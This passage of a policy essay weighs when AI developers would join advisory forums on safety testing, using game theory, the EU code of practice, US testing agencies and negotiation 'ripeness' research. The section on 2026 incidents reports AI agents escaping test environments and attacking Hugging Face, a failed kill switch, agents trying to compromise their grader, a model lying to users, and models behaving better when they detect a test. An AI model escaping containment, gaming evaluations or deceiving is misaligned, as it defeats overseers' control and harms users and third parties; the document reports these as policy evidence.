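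The value of 10 depends on what the agency would do if it didn't adopt the protocol. Suppose the protocol would leave the developer 4 better off than no test, and the test the agency would write without help would leave it 6 worse off. Adoption is then worth the difference, which is 10. If the agency can't impose a test, the alternative is no test, so adoption is worth only 4 and the developer joins only if the chance of adoption is above 50 per cent. An agency that can impose a test can therefore attract firms at a much lower chance of adoption than one that can't.

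The developer should also consider how much its own work changes the chance of adoption. If the agency has a 50 per cent chance of adopting the protocol with the developer's help and a 40 per cent chance without it, the developer's contribution is worth only 1, which is less than the cost. The developer would then do better to let its rivals write the protocol.

Similar arithmetic shows why the agency should not promise to adopt whatever the developers agree on. Suppose a strict protocol is worth 10 to the developers and a lax one 14, and the agency would adopt the strict one half the time and the lax one a tenth of the time. Before costs, the strict protocol has an expected value of 5 and the lax one 1.4, so the developers write the strict one. If the agency had made that promise, the values would be 10 and 14, and the developers would write the lax one because they would no longer risk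 a refusal.

### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest real example of this argument. The AI Act gives developers of the most advanced models broad duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the code describes how to fulfil them. The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, so developers did not control it. The chairs spent nine months leading the work on the safety chapter, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that model providers took part along with smaller firms, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups.

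*Article 56* of the Act also let the Commission write common rules itself if the code was not finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. The code was due by 2 May. The final version appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late but about three weeks before the August deadline. The Commission and the board of member states then confirmed that it was adequate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

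The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, as the law firm UGGC Avocats reports in *AI Act*.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to meet the duties behind it either way. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and UGGC Avocats says the Commission has told such companies to expect stricter controls. For companies that sign, the Commission says it will concentrate on whether they adhere to the code, so signing makes enforcement more predictable but doesn't exempt them from it.

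The Commission also kept the power to enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in Europe, had found the office very cooperative until then.

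According to a passage from the Commission's website quoted by AI for Less Suffering, signatories have also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. Formally, this is very close to an advisory forum in which the agency keeps the decision, because rivals meet under an official whose agency can fine them.

The code supports the argument that firms will contribute without a vote. Large developers took part in drafting it and then signed, although the Commission could have rejected the text. But they knew that binding duties would begin in August 2025 and that they would need some way to meet them. Their participation is therefore weak evidence of what they would do for an agency without legal backing.

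### Testing without a veto in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has extensive access to models and no power over their release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Experts from other parts of government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

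All of this is voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* explains that the center has no permanent legal standing and that by May Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would provide it. NIST, the standards institute that houses the center, says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI concluded that a model was dangerous, it could warn the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer could still release the model.

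An agency without a veto can still have influence if it publishes its findings, because customers, journalists and legislators can react to them. But the center has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). Members of Congress began asking why in August. The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

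Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that officials could tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. They may be right, but informal reporting would not change the center's legal powers.

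The public also knows little about the rules for federal testing. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House said on 3 August it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Until there is a law, a forum will have trouble finding a federal agency to advise that has the power to say no to frontier models.

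### Proposals in Australia and California

If parliament agrees, Australia's proposal of November 2026 would give public bodies much more to do: the state would write the standards, test the models and punish violations. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in Information Age, reports that the government's AI Safety Institute would assess models independently, alongside the new regulator. An earlier Information Age article reports that an Office of AI in the prime minister's department is to draft the standards.

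None of this is law yet. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the government was still writing the bills when it announced the regulator and expected to introduce legislation in early 2027. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement gives no starting date or threshold for deciding which models the law would cover. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people who can do the testing.

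This is probably a good moment for developers to offer a common test method. They know the government wants independent evaluation, but the details are still undecided. In a year the agency may have written its own test, and developers would have to persuade the agency to change it.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would leave more to private bodies. The state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify developers, and a certified developer would have a defence in some lawsuits over harm that its AI caused. The attorney general could withdraw an organisation's designation but would not review each certificate or decide about individual models. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

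### Capture

An agency can keep all its legal powers and still decide as the industry wishes. This is called regulatory capture, and it does not require bribery. Officials who learn almost everything they know about a risk from developers may come to see it as developers do. An agency's lack of knowledge makes firms' contributions valuable, but it also makes capture more likely.

There is some reason to worry that the European code gave developers what they wanted. IAPP reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, recommended it to companies by saying that AI stakeholders had helped design it and that it was "aligned with their needs". But independent chairs led the drafting, and participants included groups that don't sell models. Meta's refusal also suggests that the code was not simply what developers wanted, although a code can suit most of an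 industry even if one company objects to it.

Defenders of forums can also reply that, without a forum, companies will still influence an agency in private meetings, where their opponents cannot answer them. This is a fair argument for forums that keep public records, but it gives little support to a forum that meets in secret.

The agency's ability to check what the firms tell it matters more. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding EU duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has made a start by appointing a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Capture seems to be the most serious objection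 to advisory forums, and legal authority alone does not answer it. The agency also needs people who can rerun a developer's test and notice when the result is wrong.

### Tokenism

The opposite worry is that the agency will hold meetings and then ignore what people say. Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research organisation, describes this happening in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025). In November 2023, at the first workshop for the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor), she asked that every working group address civil society's concerns, including discrimination. The organisers did not arrange this, and the proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and security.

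This is one participant's account, and the organisers may have had good reasons. An agency that followed every suggestion would have given up its authority, so a rejected suggestion does not prove that the consultation was token. But people whose suggestions are rejected need some way to tell whether anyone considered them. The obvious remedy is a duty to explain, and the Department of Education's promise of a detailed written explanation shows that an agency can accept such a duty and still keep the decision.

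AI developers are less exposed to tokenism than the other participants because an agency that wants to test unreleased models needs their cooperation, at least where the law does not compel it. A civil society group has no model to withhold. If the agency ignores only participants with nothing to withhold, its tokenism helps the industry capture the agency.

### Empty threats

The argument for contributing without a vote fails if nobody believes the agency will act. In the invented example above, the developer then needs a 50 per cent chance of adoption instead of 20 per cent.

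Europe is the main test so far. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. The groups behind the open letter plainly fear that the Commission will stop at questions, and they urge it to go on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

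It is too early to say they are right. The AI Office had held its powers for less than four months, and asking for documents is a sensible first step. An agency can be credible without fining many companies, but it would help if developers had seen it order at least one correction.

In the United States, the threat comes mostly from laws that do not exist yet. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys that Uuk cites from the Financial Times. That may make legislation more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. For now, a developer deciding whether to help write a protocol for CAISI has more reason to consider how regulators in Brussels, and perhaps later in Canberra, might use it.

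## Ripeness: when the issue and the parties are ready

An agency can have all the authority it needs and still start a forum before the issue is ripe. First, the technical question has to be mature, meaning that existing methods can answer it. Second, the parties have to find the present situation painful and see a way out. Third, a deadline has to make some decision unavoidable. Harter's list included the first and third conditions, while the second comes mostly from research on wars.

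A working test, demand for one, and a deadline can each exist without the others. Chemists may have a good test for a contaminant that no manufacturer worries about, or manufacturers may badly want a test that no chemist knows how to build. A law may require a standard by June even though nobody has a test or wants one.

### A stalemate that hurts and a way out

Proposals for ending a war often exist for years before the two sides take them up. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, explains the delay with two conditions. Both sides have to believe that they are in a hurting stalemate, in which neither can win by escalating and the deadlock hurts both, though not always equally or for the same reasons. Both also have to see a way out, which means sensing that a solution is possible, even if they have no particular one in mind, and that the other side is willing to look for it too. A recent or approaching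 catastrophe helps, because it shows how much worse things could get.

One of his examples is El Salvador, where the FMLN guerrillas launched the largest offensive of the civil war in November 1989 and entered the capital. They failed to dislodge the government or start a popular uprising, but the country's elites saw that the army could not protect them. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, later wrote that this was when serious negotiation became possible.

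Zartman considers ripeness necessary for talks to begin, but not sufficient. Somebody still has to seize the moment, which may pass quickly. His theory covers only the start of talks. To finish them, the parties need the prospect of a better future as well as a painful present. He would like to find negotiations that began because of such a prospect alone, but knows of very few.

Relying on pain to make parties negotiate has two drawbacks. Pain sometimes makes a party more stubborn, as when Iran's leaders treated American pressure during the hostage crisis as another reason to resist. Prevention is also difficult, because parties are least willing to negotiate before anything has gone wrong. This suggests that AI developers will be most willing to agree on safety testing just after an accident.

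### Rivals instead of combatants

Combatants cause most of each other's pain, so each can offer to stop, whereas developers suffer mostly from their own failures and from the reactions of customers, courts and governments. A developer can reduce some of this by itself, for example by hiring outside testers. Developers are therefore deadlocked only over problems that a firm cannot solve alone, such as new rules that follow a competitor's accident. A firm that gains from the accident may not feel deadlocked.

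Zartman mentions that a hurting stalemate turns the parties' prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. Invented payoffs show what that could mean for two developers. If both test thoroughly, each gets 3. If both are careless, each gets 2. If only one tests thoroughly, it gets 1, and the careless firm gets 4 because it releases its model sooner. Each firm does better by being careless, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

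Suppose a run of accidents lowers the payoff for joint carelessness from 2 to 0. A firm with a careless rival now does better by testing (1 instead of 0), but a firm with a careful rival still does better by cutting corners (4 instead of 3). The accidents have given both firms a reason to negotiate, but not to trust each other to keep an agreement.

The stakes are also lower than in a war, because developers can agree on a test and keep competing over everything else, while combatants may have to share power with people who tried to kill them. The Program on Negotiation's *Ripeness Theory in Dispute Resolution* applies the same two conditions to ordinary disputes and deal-making, so extending them to business is plausible. Still, nearly all the evidence comes from armed conflict, and firms may need less pain than armies do before they negotiate.

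### Recognising ripeness before the talks succeed

The best-known objection is that people recognise ripeness only afterwards, judging it by whether the talks succeeded. Kleiboer (1994), in *Ripeness of Conflict*, examined whether the idea was any use to outsiders deciding when to step in. Zartman counts her among several critics who accuse him of confusing ripeness with its results.

He replies that researchers can look for signs of ripeness whether or not talks follow. One sign is that leaders say the conflict can't go on, and figures on casualties and costs support this. Another is whether leaders say a deal with the other side is possible, which is especially informative when they change their minds. He admits that the theory can't predict when a ripe moment will arrive.

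This answers the charge of circularity, since a moment could show all the signs and still come to nothing. But it doesn't show that people can read the signs correctly. James Baker, then US secretary of state, visited Belgrade in June 1991 and concluded that the Yugoslav parties did not yet feel enough urgency for serious talks. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the Bosnian war, called this "a crucial misreading".

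Eamonn O'Kane, in *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?* (2006), uses the Northern Ireland peace process to argue that ripeness theory cannot predict when a conflict is ready for resolution. In his view, a military stalemate had existed since the early 1970s, more than twenty years before the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. He thinks mediators should keep looking for movement instead of waiting for a ripe moment.

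Connolly and Doyle (2015), in *Ripe moments for Exiting Political Violence*, tried to answer him by examining the agreements of 1973, 1985 and 1998 using only information available at the time. They judged separately how ready each party was, and asked whether its leaders could keep their own supporters while negotiating.

In 1973 the Irish government and the moderate nationalists were very ready for an agreement to share power, but many unionist politicians were not. Some who later backed the agreement had opposed sharing power before the election that June. Within four weeks of the signing, the governing council of the main unionist party rejected the agreement by 53 per cent to 47, and the agreement collapsed the following May. Connolly and Doyle argue that differences like these explain why the 1998 agreement did better. Their method is a clear improvement, but they already knew how each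 agreement had ended when they decided what to look for, and a convener would not know the outcome in advance.

### Readiness as a matter of degree

In *Whither Ripeness Theory?* (2005), the social psychologist Dean Pruitt replaces the single ripe moment with a measure for each party, which he calls readiness. Readiness grows with a party's motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that negotiation will work. Pressure from powerful outsiders can increase it, and strong enough pressure can lead even a pessimistic party to negotiate. An agency about to write its own test could have the same effect on a developer.

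Exploratory contacts also require less readiness than formal talks. In South Africa, a mining company executive arranged secret meetings in England between officers of the African National Congress and white academics close to the government. Pruitt (2015) reports in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict* that after three years of discussion the government was optimistic enough to recognise the organisation and free political prisoners. If developers are only partly ready, a convener could likewise begin with quiet conversations among their technical staff.

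Those contacts went unusually well, which Pruitt attributes to each side needing the other's active help. The government needed the ANC to end the unrest and sanctions, and the ANC needed the government to get a democratic constitution. In Northern Ireland, the IRA could offer the British little except to stop attacking them, and the two sides communicated for about nine years through a chain of intermediaries. Developers are probably closer to the South African case, because they need rivals to find their blind spots and use the same methods, not merely leave them alone.

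Readiness theory also has limits, and GSDRC, a research service on development and conflict, lists two that apply here in its summary of the 2005 paper. The theory concerns conflicts between two parties, and it explains past peace processes better than it predicts future ones. A forum may have five developers, each at a different level of readiness. Cantekin, in *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution*, suggests using the two theories in turn, first to understand each party separately and then to see how the parties fit together. That order seems right for a convener too.

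### Signs a convener could check

The table below lists questions, based on these ideas, that a convener could answer before inviting anyone. Checking the technical signs requires a few weeks of trials, and checking the others requires interviews and public records.

| Part of ripeness | Encouraging sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Technical maturity | Two teams test the same model and get similar scores | The score depends mainly on who ran the test |
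| Technical maturity | Outside experts recheck a sample of the answers and find few errors | Only the people who wrote the answers have checked them |
| Technical maturity | Models behave the same way when testers disguise the test | Models behave better when they can tell that it is a test |
| Felt cost | A developer has delayed a release or paused work because of the problem | Its executives express concern but change nothing |
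| Way out | Each developer can describe a joint arrangement it would accept, and thinks the others might accept it | Everyone favours cooperation and nobody names terms |
| Way out | The developer's representative can commit staff and access to models | Colleagues in charge of the next release can overrule the representative |
| Deadline | A law sets a date and says what will happen if the forum produces nothing | The date can slip without any cost to the developers |

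The row about representatives reflects possible divisions within each firm. Görzig and Hofmann (2016), in *The Hurting Way Out*, find that a generous way out can keep the factions of one party from reaching the hurting stalemate at the same time. Similarly, a developer's safety staff may be eager for a forum while its product managers see no reason to slow down.

A convener should write the answers down before the first meeting and publish them afterwards, including the answers for forums that never start. These records would provide evidence on rejected cases, which research on negotiated rulemaking lacks. Researchers should compare the answers with more than one level of success. *Moments of Opportunity* (2001), a study of long-running international rivalries, found that the conditions favouring short-term success in mediation differ significantly from those favouring lasting improvement.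 Signs that developers will attend and agree may therefore be poor predictors of whether their models become safer.

### What the 2026 incidents cost

The developers' situation became much more painful between July and September 2026. In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law firm Holland & Knight says the industry experienced this as a wake-up call. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that by the end of September, Google, Anthropic and Meta had also confirmed that models had escaped test environments, and OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had reached government websites in Australia and the United States. In another incident, an automatic kill switch failed, and engineers needed more than two hours to stop the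 model by hand.

This visibly harmed OpenAI. It paused some of its training and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not met the company's safety standards. California then sued the company. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

The evidence for other developers is more mixed. The heads of Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported a slower pace of development, but making a statement requires much less sacrifice than cancelling a release. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that developers already have strong incentives to move safely without coordination. If he believes this, Meta may be hurt by the current situation and still see no need for a forum.

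Several developers seem to see a way out. Elon Musk proposed that competing firms test each other's models before release. OpenAI said in September that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Fladgate also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models.

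The incidents may not have created that last opening. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* suggests that the two firms were close to an agreement before the incidents became public. If so, they had a way out before they felt much pain but did not take it. This fits Zartman's claim that a party needs both pain and a way out, although a single deal can fail for many other reasons.

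By late 2026, OpenAI was feeling serious harm from the status quo, Anthropic and Google were probably feeling substantial harm, and the harm to Meta and xAI was harder to judge. The broad solution was clear, but its details were still unsettled. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes developers and outside evaluators still arguing in October over what the evaluators could publish.

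### How mature the test methods are

The incidents also showed that some of the tests were immature. In July the trial itself caused the harm, because the agents escaped the environment meant to contain them. A forum should not ask five developers to adopt a hacking test until somebody can run it without endangering other people's computers.

A test with written questions is easier to contain, but errors in its answer key can still make the results misleading. Suppose the official key is wrong on 20 of the 200 virology questions in the earlier invented case. A model that knows the right answer to 88 per cent of the questions, spread evenly, will match the key on about 158 of them. Its score of 79 per cent falls just below the 80 per cent threshold, so it does not trigger the extra safeguards. Errors in running a test are similarly misleading.

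Tests of behaviour are less mature than tests of knowledge, because a model may act differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Holland & Knight reports that agents in the July trial tried to compromise the system grading them, so some had evidently worked out that they were being graded. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and badly elsewhere, so a good result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. A bad result is more informative. OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was adept at lying to users, and the company acted on the finding.

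Models also do longer tasks than many tests cover. They use tools, write and run code, and keep track of long conversations, so a risk may appear only after many steps. According to Kumari, Anthropic also argued in its November paper on single-prompt tests that a model's refusal rate on harmful requests may not reveal how it behaves in real use.

Building longer tests is slow, partly because testers need people to do the same tasks for comparison. If a task takes a skilled person a month, having three people do each of 20 such tasks requires 60 months of skilled work. By the time the results are ready, developers may have released models that can do still longer tasks.

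Developers could probably agree now on how to run and report tests of knowledge, provided that outsiders check the answers. Tests of what agents do over long periods do not seem ready for a shared pass mark. This matters for the capability checkpoints in Amodei's pacing proposal, which depend on accurate measurement. They would require extra safety certification once a model showed, for example, a certain success rate at exploiting software.

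### Dates in law and dates in plans

Europe has the clearest deadlines because the AI Act fixed the dates for the code of practice. California has set a shorter deadline for a smaller task. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend improvements to the state's AI safety laws within two months, which is enough time to write recommendations but hardly enough to develop and check a new test.

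Voluntary plans in the United States have been less definite. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House finished its framework for testing models' hacking abilities only weeks after the agents had breached companies. But the framework has no public starting date, so developers have no date to prepare for.

Even an established voluntary practice can end without notice. For about two years, most large developers had let government testers examine major models before or soon after release. Anthropic then decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. The decision drew criticism and strengthened the case for giving the institute legal powers, but Anthropic had broken no law.

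Congress could set a firm date, though developers can't count on it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes, so even a bill that every Democrat voted for would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, possibly including a duty to report incidents to Congress.

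A forum that advises the European Commission therefore works under a real deadline, while one that advises a US federal agency mostly does not. It is too early to tell for Australia and California, where the proposals are still unsettled.

### Standardising early or waiting

If a forum started in late 2026, developers would be under unusual pressure to agree on testing methods that are not yet fully developed. The risk is that the pressure may fade before the methods improve. Developers and officials may then want to announce a test quickly, and the easiest one to agree on is likely to be one that every developer already passes.

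Waiting also has drawbacks, because each developer goes on using its own methods, the results stay hard to compare, and the agency may write a worse test by itself. Whether to start early depends on how soon the first test would be replaced. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers build ten dangerous models a year. Today's test would catch four of them, and a better one, ready in a year, would catch eight. Over five years, a forum that adopts today's test and keeps it catches 20 models, while a forum that waits for the better test catches 32. A forum that adopts today's test and replaces it after a year catches 36. In this example, starting early is better than waiting if the replacement comes in less than two years.

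That may be optimistic. Firms that pass a test have little reason to want a harder one, and an agency may need a long procedure to change a test it has written into a rule. The example also omits the risk of false reassurance, since a weak test could be worse than none if developers drop other precautions for any model that passes. An agency that retains authority can reduce both problems by accepting a method for only one year and not treating a pass as proof of safety.

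The forum can also choose work that needs less maturity. Rivals can look for flaws in each other's models without first agreeing on a score, and what they find should help them design better tests. They can also agree on what to report. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises ten voluntary practices that three US agencies, including NIST, published in October for organisations that train or test AI agents. The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. They also define a near miss and advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their controls.

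These definitions may need revision, but they don't require anyone to decide how dangerous a score of 80 per cent is. If developers began reporting incidents and near misses in the same terms, a forum would have better evidence for choosing its first thresholds. Crocker, the American diplomat who mediated between Angola and South Africa in the 1980s, similarly said of conflicts that the absence of ripeness "does not tell us to walk away and do nothing" (quoted in Zartman).

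## Mutual commitment: why each firm needs assurance about the others

A developer may think an issue is ripe and trust the agency to decide sensibly, yet stay out of a forum because it doubts its rivals will do their part. If it delays a release to run the agreed tests and its rivals don't, it loses customers to them and the industry becomes hardly any safer. Mutual commitment means that each party credibly promises to take part and carry out what the forum agrees, provided the others do too.

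### Attending, disclosing and acting

A developer can keep one part of this commitment while breaking another. Attending meetings takes little effort, and everyone can see who is missing. Disclosure is riskier, because a developer that reports a failed safeguard gives its rivals something to use against it. It is also harder to check, since the rivals don't know what the firm left out. Acting on the results is usually the most expensive part. A developer that has promised extra safeguards above a certain score may have to postpone a profitable product, and its managers will be tempted to find reasons why the score doesn't count.

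The agency has to commit something as well. It can't promise to adopt the forum's work without giving up its authority, but it can promise to send an official to the meetings, provide people able to rerun a test, and reply by a set date. A developer that lends three engineers to a forum for six months probably won't lend them again if nobody at the agency reads the draft. Developers in the United States have some reason to worry about this, since the federal center that tests their models has a small budget and no permanent director.

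### Two games

Game theorists distinguish two situations in which cooperation may fail even though everybody would gain from it. One is the prisoner's dilemma, which the two developers in the earlier example about ripeness faced. Assuring a firm in that position that its rival will be careful does not help, because the firm gains by cutting corners whatever its rival does.

In an assurance game, a party wants to cooperate if the others cooperate and to defect if they defect. It is also called the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. No hunter gains by deserting when everyone else is sure to join, so the hunt fails only if the hunters doubt each other.

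Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to join a forum. Joining is worth 4 to a developer if all the others join and 0 otherwise. Staying out is worth 3 if all the others join, because the developer benefits from their work, and 1 otherwise. If *p* is the chance that all the others join, the expected value of joining is 4*p* and that of staying out is 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. The developer therefore joins only if it thinks *p* is above 50 per cent.

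A developer will join only if it sees about an even chance or better that all four of its rivals will join. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 84 per cent likely to join, since 0.84 to the fourth power is about a half. A developer that thinks each rival is 80 per cent likely to join puts the chance of all four joining at 41 per cent and stays out. If all five developers reason this way, the forum never meets, even though each would have preferred full membership.

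Real developers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. Once two of the four rivals have visibly joined, each of the remaining two needs to be only 71 per cent likely to join. The first firm to join makes the decision easier for the rest but takes the largest risk of ending up with 0.

Whether AI developers face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma probably depends on what they promise to do. Sharing a test method looks like an assurance game, because a firm gains little by running a different test while its rivals use a common one. Delaying a release looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that releases while all its rivals wait has the market to itself.

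The dilemma is easier to escape when it is repeated. A developer that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later, which makes cheating less valuable and can turn the dilemma into something like an assurance game. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make this point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, but warn that very rapid progress would weaken the effect. If one developer could gain a decisive lead in a single step, its rivals might have no later chance to retaliate.

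### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, generalize the calculation above. A party's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if only it cooperates, *c* if only it defects, and *d* if both defect. If *p* is the chance that the other party cooperates, cooperating is worthwhile when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Cooperation can be made more likely in five ways, one for each variable. High trust means a larger *p*, shared upside a larger *a*, low exposure a larger *b*, low advantage a smaller *c*, and shared downside a smaller *d*. The table shows the effect of changing each of the four payoffs by half a point in the invented forum.

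| Factor | Change in the example | Required chance that all four rivals join | Required chance for each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 50% | 84% |
| Shared upside | Joining with everyone pays 4.5 instead of 4 | 40% | 80% |
| Low exposure | Joining without everyone pays 0.5 instead of 0 | 33% | 76% |
| Low advantage | Staying out while the rest join pays 2.5 instead of 3 | 40% | 80% |
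| Shared downside | Staying out when others do too pays 0.5 instead of 1 | 33% | 76% |

A forum has the most influence over trust and exposure. It can ask for small disclosures first and larger ones later, so that no developer risks much at any stage. Askell and colleagues recommend this gradual approach because it also reduces the temptation to cheat at each step. The convener can collect everyone's results before sharing any, and let a developer withdraw its material if the others don't deliver theirs.

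Shared upside depends partly on the agency, since a protocol is worth more to developers if regulators accept it. The forum has little control over the advantage of staying out. It can keep non-members from seeing its results, but it can't stop them from releasing models sooner. It also can't do much about shared downside, which comes from accidents, angry customers and the prospect of a badly written law.

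All this assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and her co-authors admit that late entrants often do better, because they can learn from the leader's mistakes and imitate its research. If that were true of AI, developers would have less reason to skimp on safety. The paper also simplifies by treating cooperation as a yes-or-no choice. In practice, a developer can run the agreed test with less effort than its rivals expected, and all of them may be unable to agree on whether it kept its commitment.

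### Pledges, contracts and penalties

The simplest way for a developer to reassure its rivals is to announce what it will do. A firm can write a public pledge in a day, and breaking it damages the firm's reputation with employees, customers and officials. But the pledge reassures rivals only if outsiders can tell when the firm has broken it. Vague pledges are the least useful to rivals for this reason, though they are also the safest for a firm to make.

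A conditional pledge takes effect only when others make the same one. In the invented forum, a developer that signs while others refuse is therefore not bound, so it gets 1 instead of 0. A developer that refuses also gets 1, even if the rest were willing, because its refusal prevents the pledge from taking effect for anybody. Signing is now the better choice if there is any chance that the others will sign. A conditional pledge would also help in a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody can stay out while everyone else cooperates.

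If a commitment takes effect only once every firm has signed it, one firm can block the whole arrangement, and a signature doesn't ensure that anyone keeps the promise once it applies. The condition that triggers a commitment also has to be clear. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. No rival could rely on this without knowing how OpenAI would decide which projects qualified.

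A contract can define a breach and let a court award damages. The cross-testing agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating in 2026 would be such a contract. Contracts work better for narrow duties, such as giving a rival's testers two weeks with a model, than for broad promises, because a judge would struggle to decide whether a developer had taken a danger seriously enough.

Outside verification lets rivals learn, without seeing a developer's secrets, whether it kept its promise. It works best together with penalties. In the earlier dilemma, cutting corners raised a firm's payoff by 1 if its rival was careful. To remove that temptation, the penalty has to be more than 4 if inspectors would catch the firm a quarter of the time, but only more than 1.25 if they would catch it 80 per cent of the time.

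Evidence from other industries suggests that voluntary schemes need some penalty for firms that don't comply. Askell and colleagues note that observers generally rate the American nuclear industry's inspection body above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They suggest the reason may be the nuclear body's agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions.

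Penalties can also do harm. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers. A careful developer spends resources on precautions and advances slowly, while a careless one advances faster but risks losing all its winnings in a disaster. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

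In the case the researchers studied most closely, a careless developer moves one and a half times as fast as a careful one. Their formulas give three ranges of risk. If carelessness leads to disaster more than 78 per cent of the time, developers choose to be careful without any rules. Between 33 and 78 per cent, two developers would do better if both were careful, but they drift into carelessness. Below 33 per cent, they earn more if both are careless.

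Punishing all carelessness helps when the risk is in the middle range. But if the punishment is cheap and effective, it also makes developers careful when the risk is low, which reduces their combined earnings. A regulator could avoid this loss by punishing carelessness only when the risk is high enough, but it rarely knows the risk of a new technology in advance.

The researchers then let developers choose whether to pledge to be careful. A developer that refused could take risks without punishment, while one that pledged and broke its word would lose speed. Developers now took risks when the danger was low and were mostly careful when it was higher. It made little difference whether the other developer or an outside institution imposed the penalty. But if punishing was burdensome compared with its effect, some developers pledged falsely to exploit careful partners.

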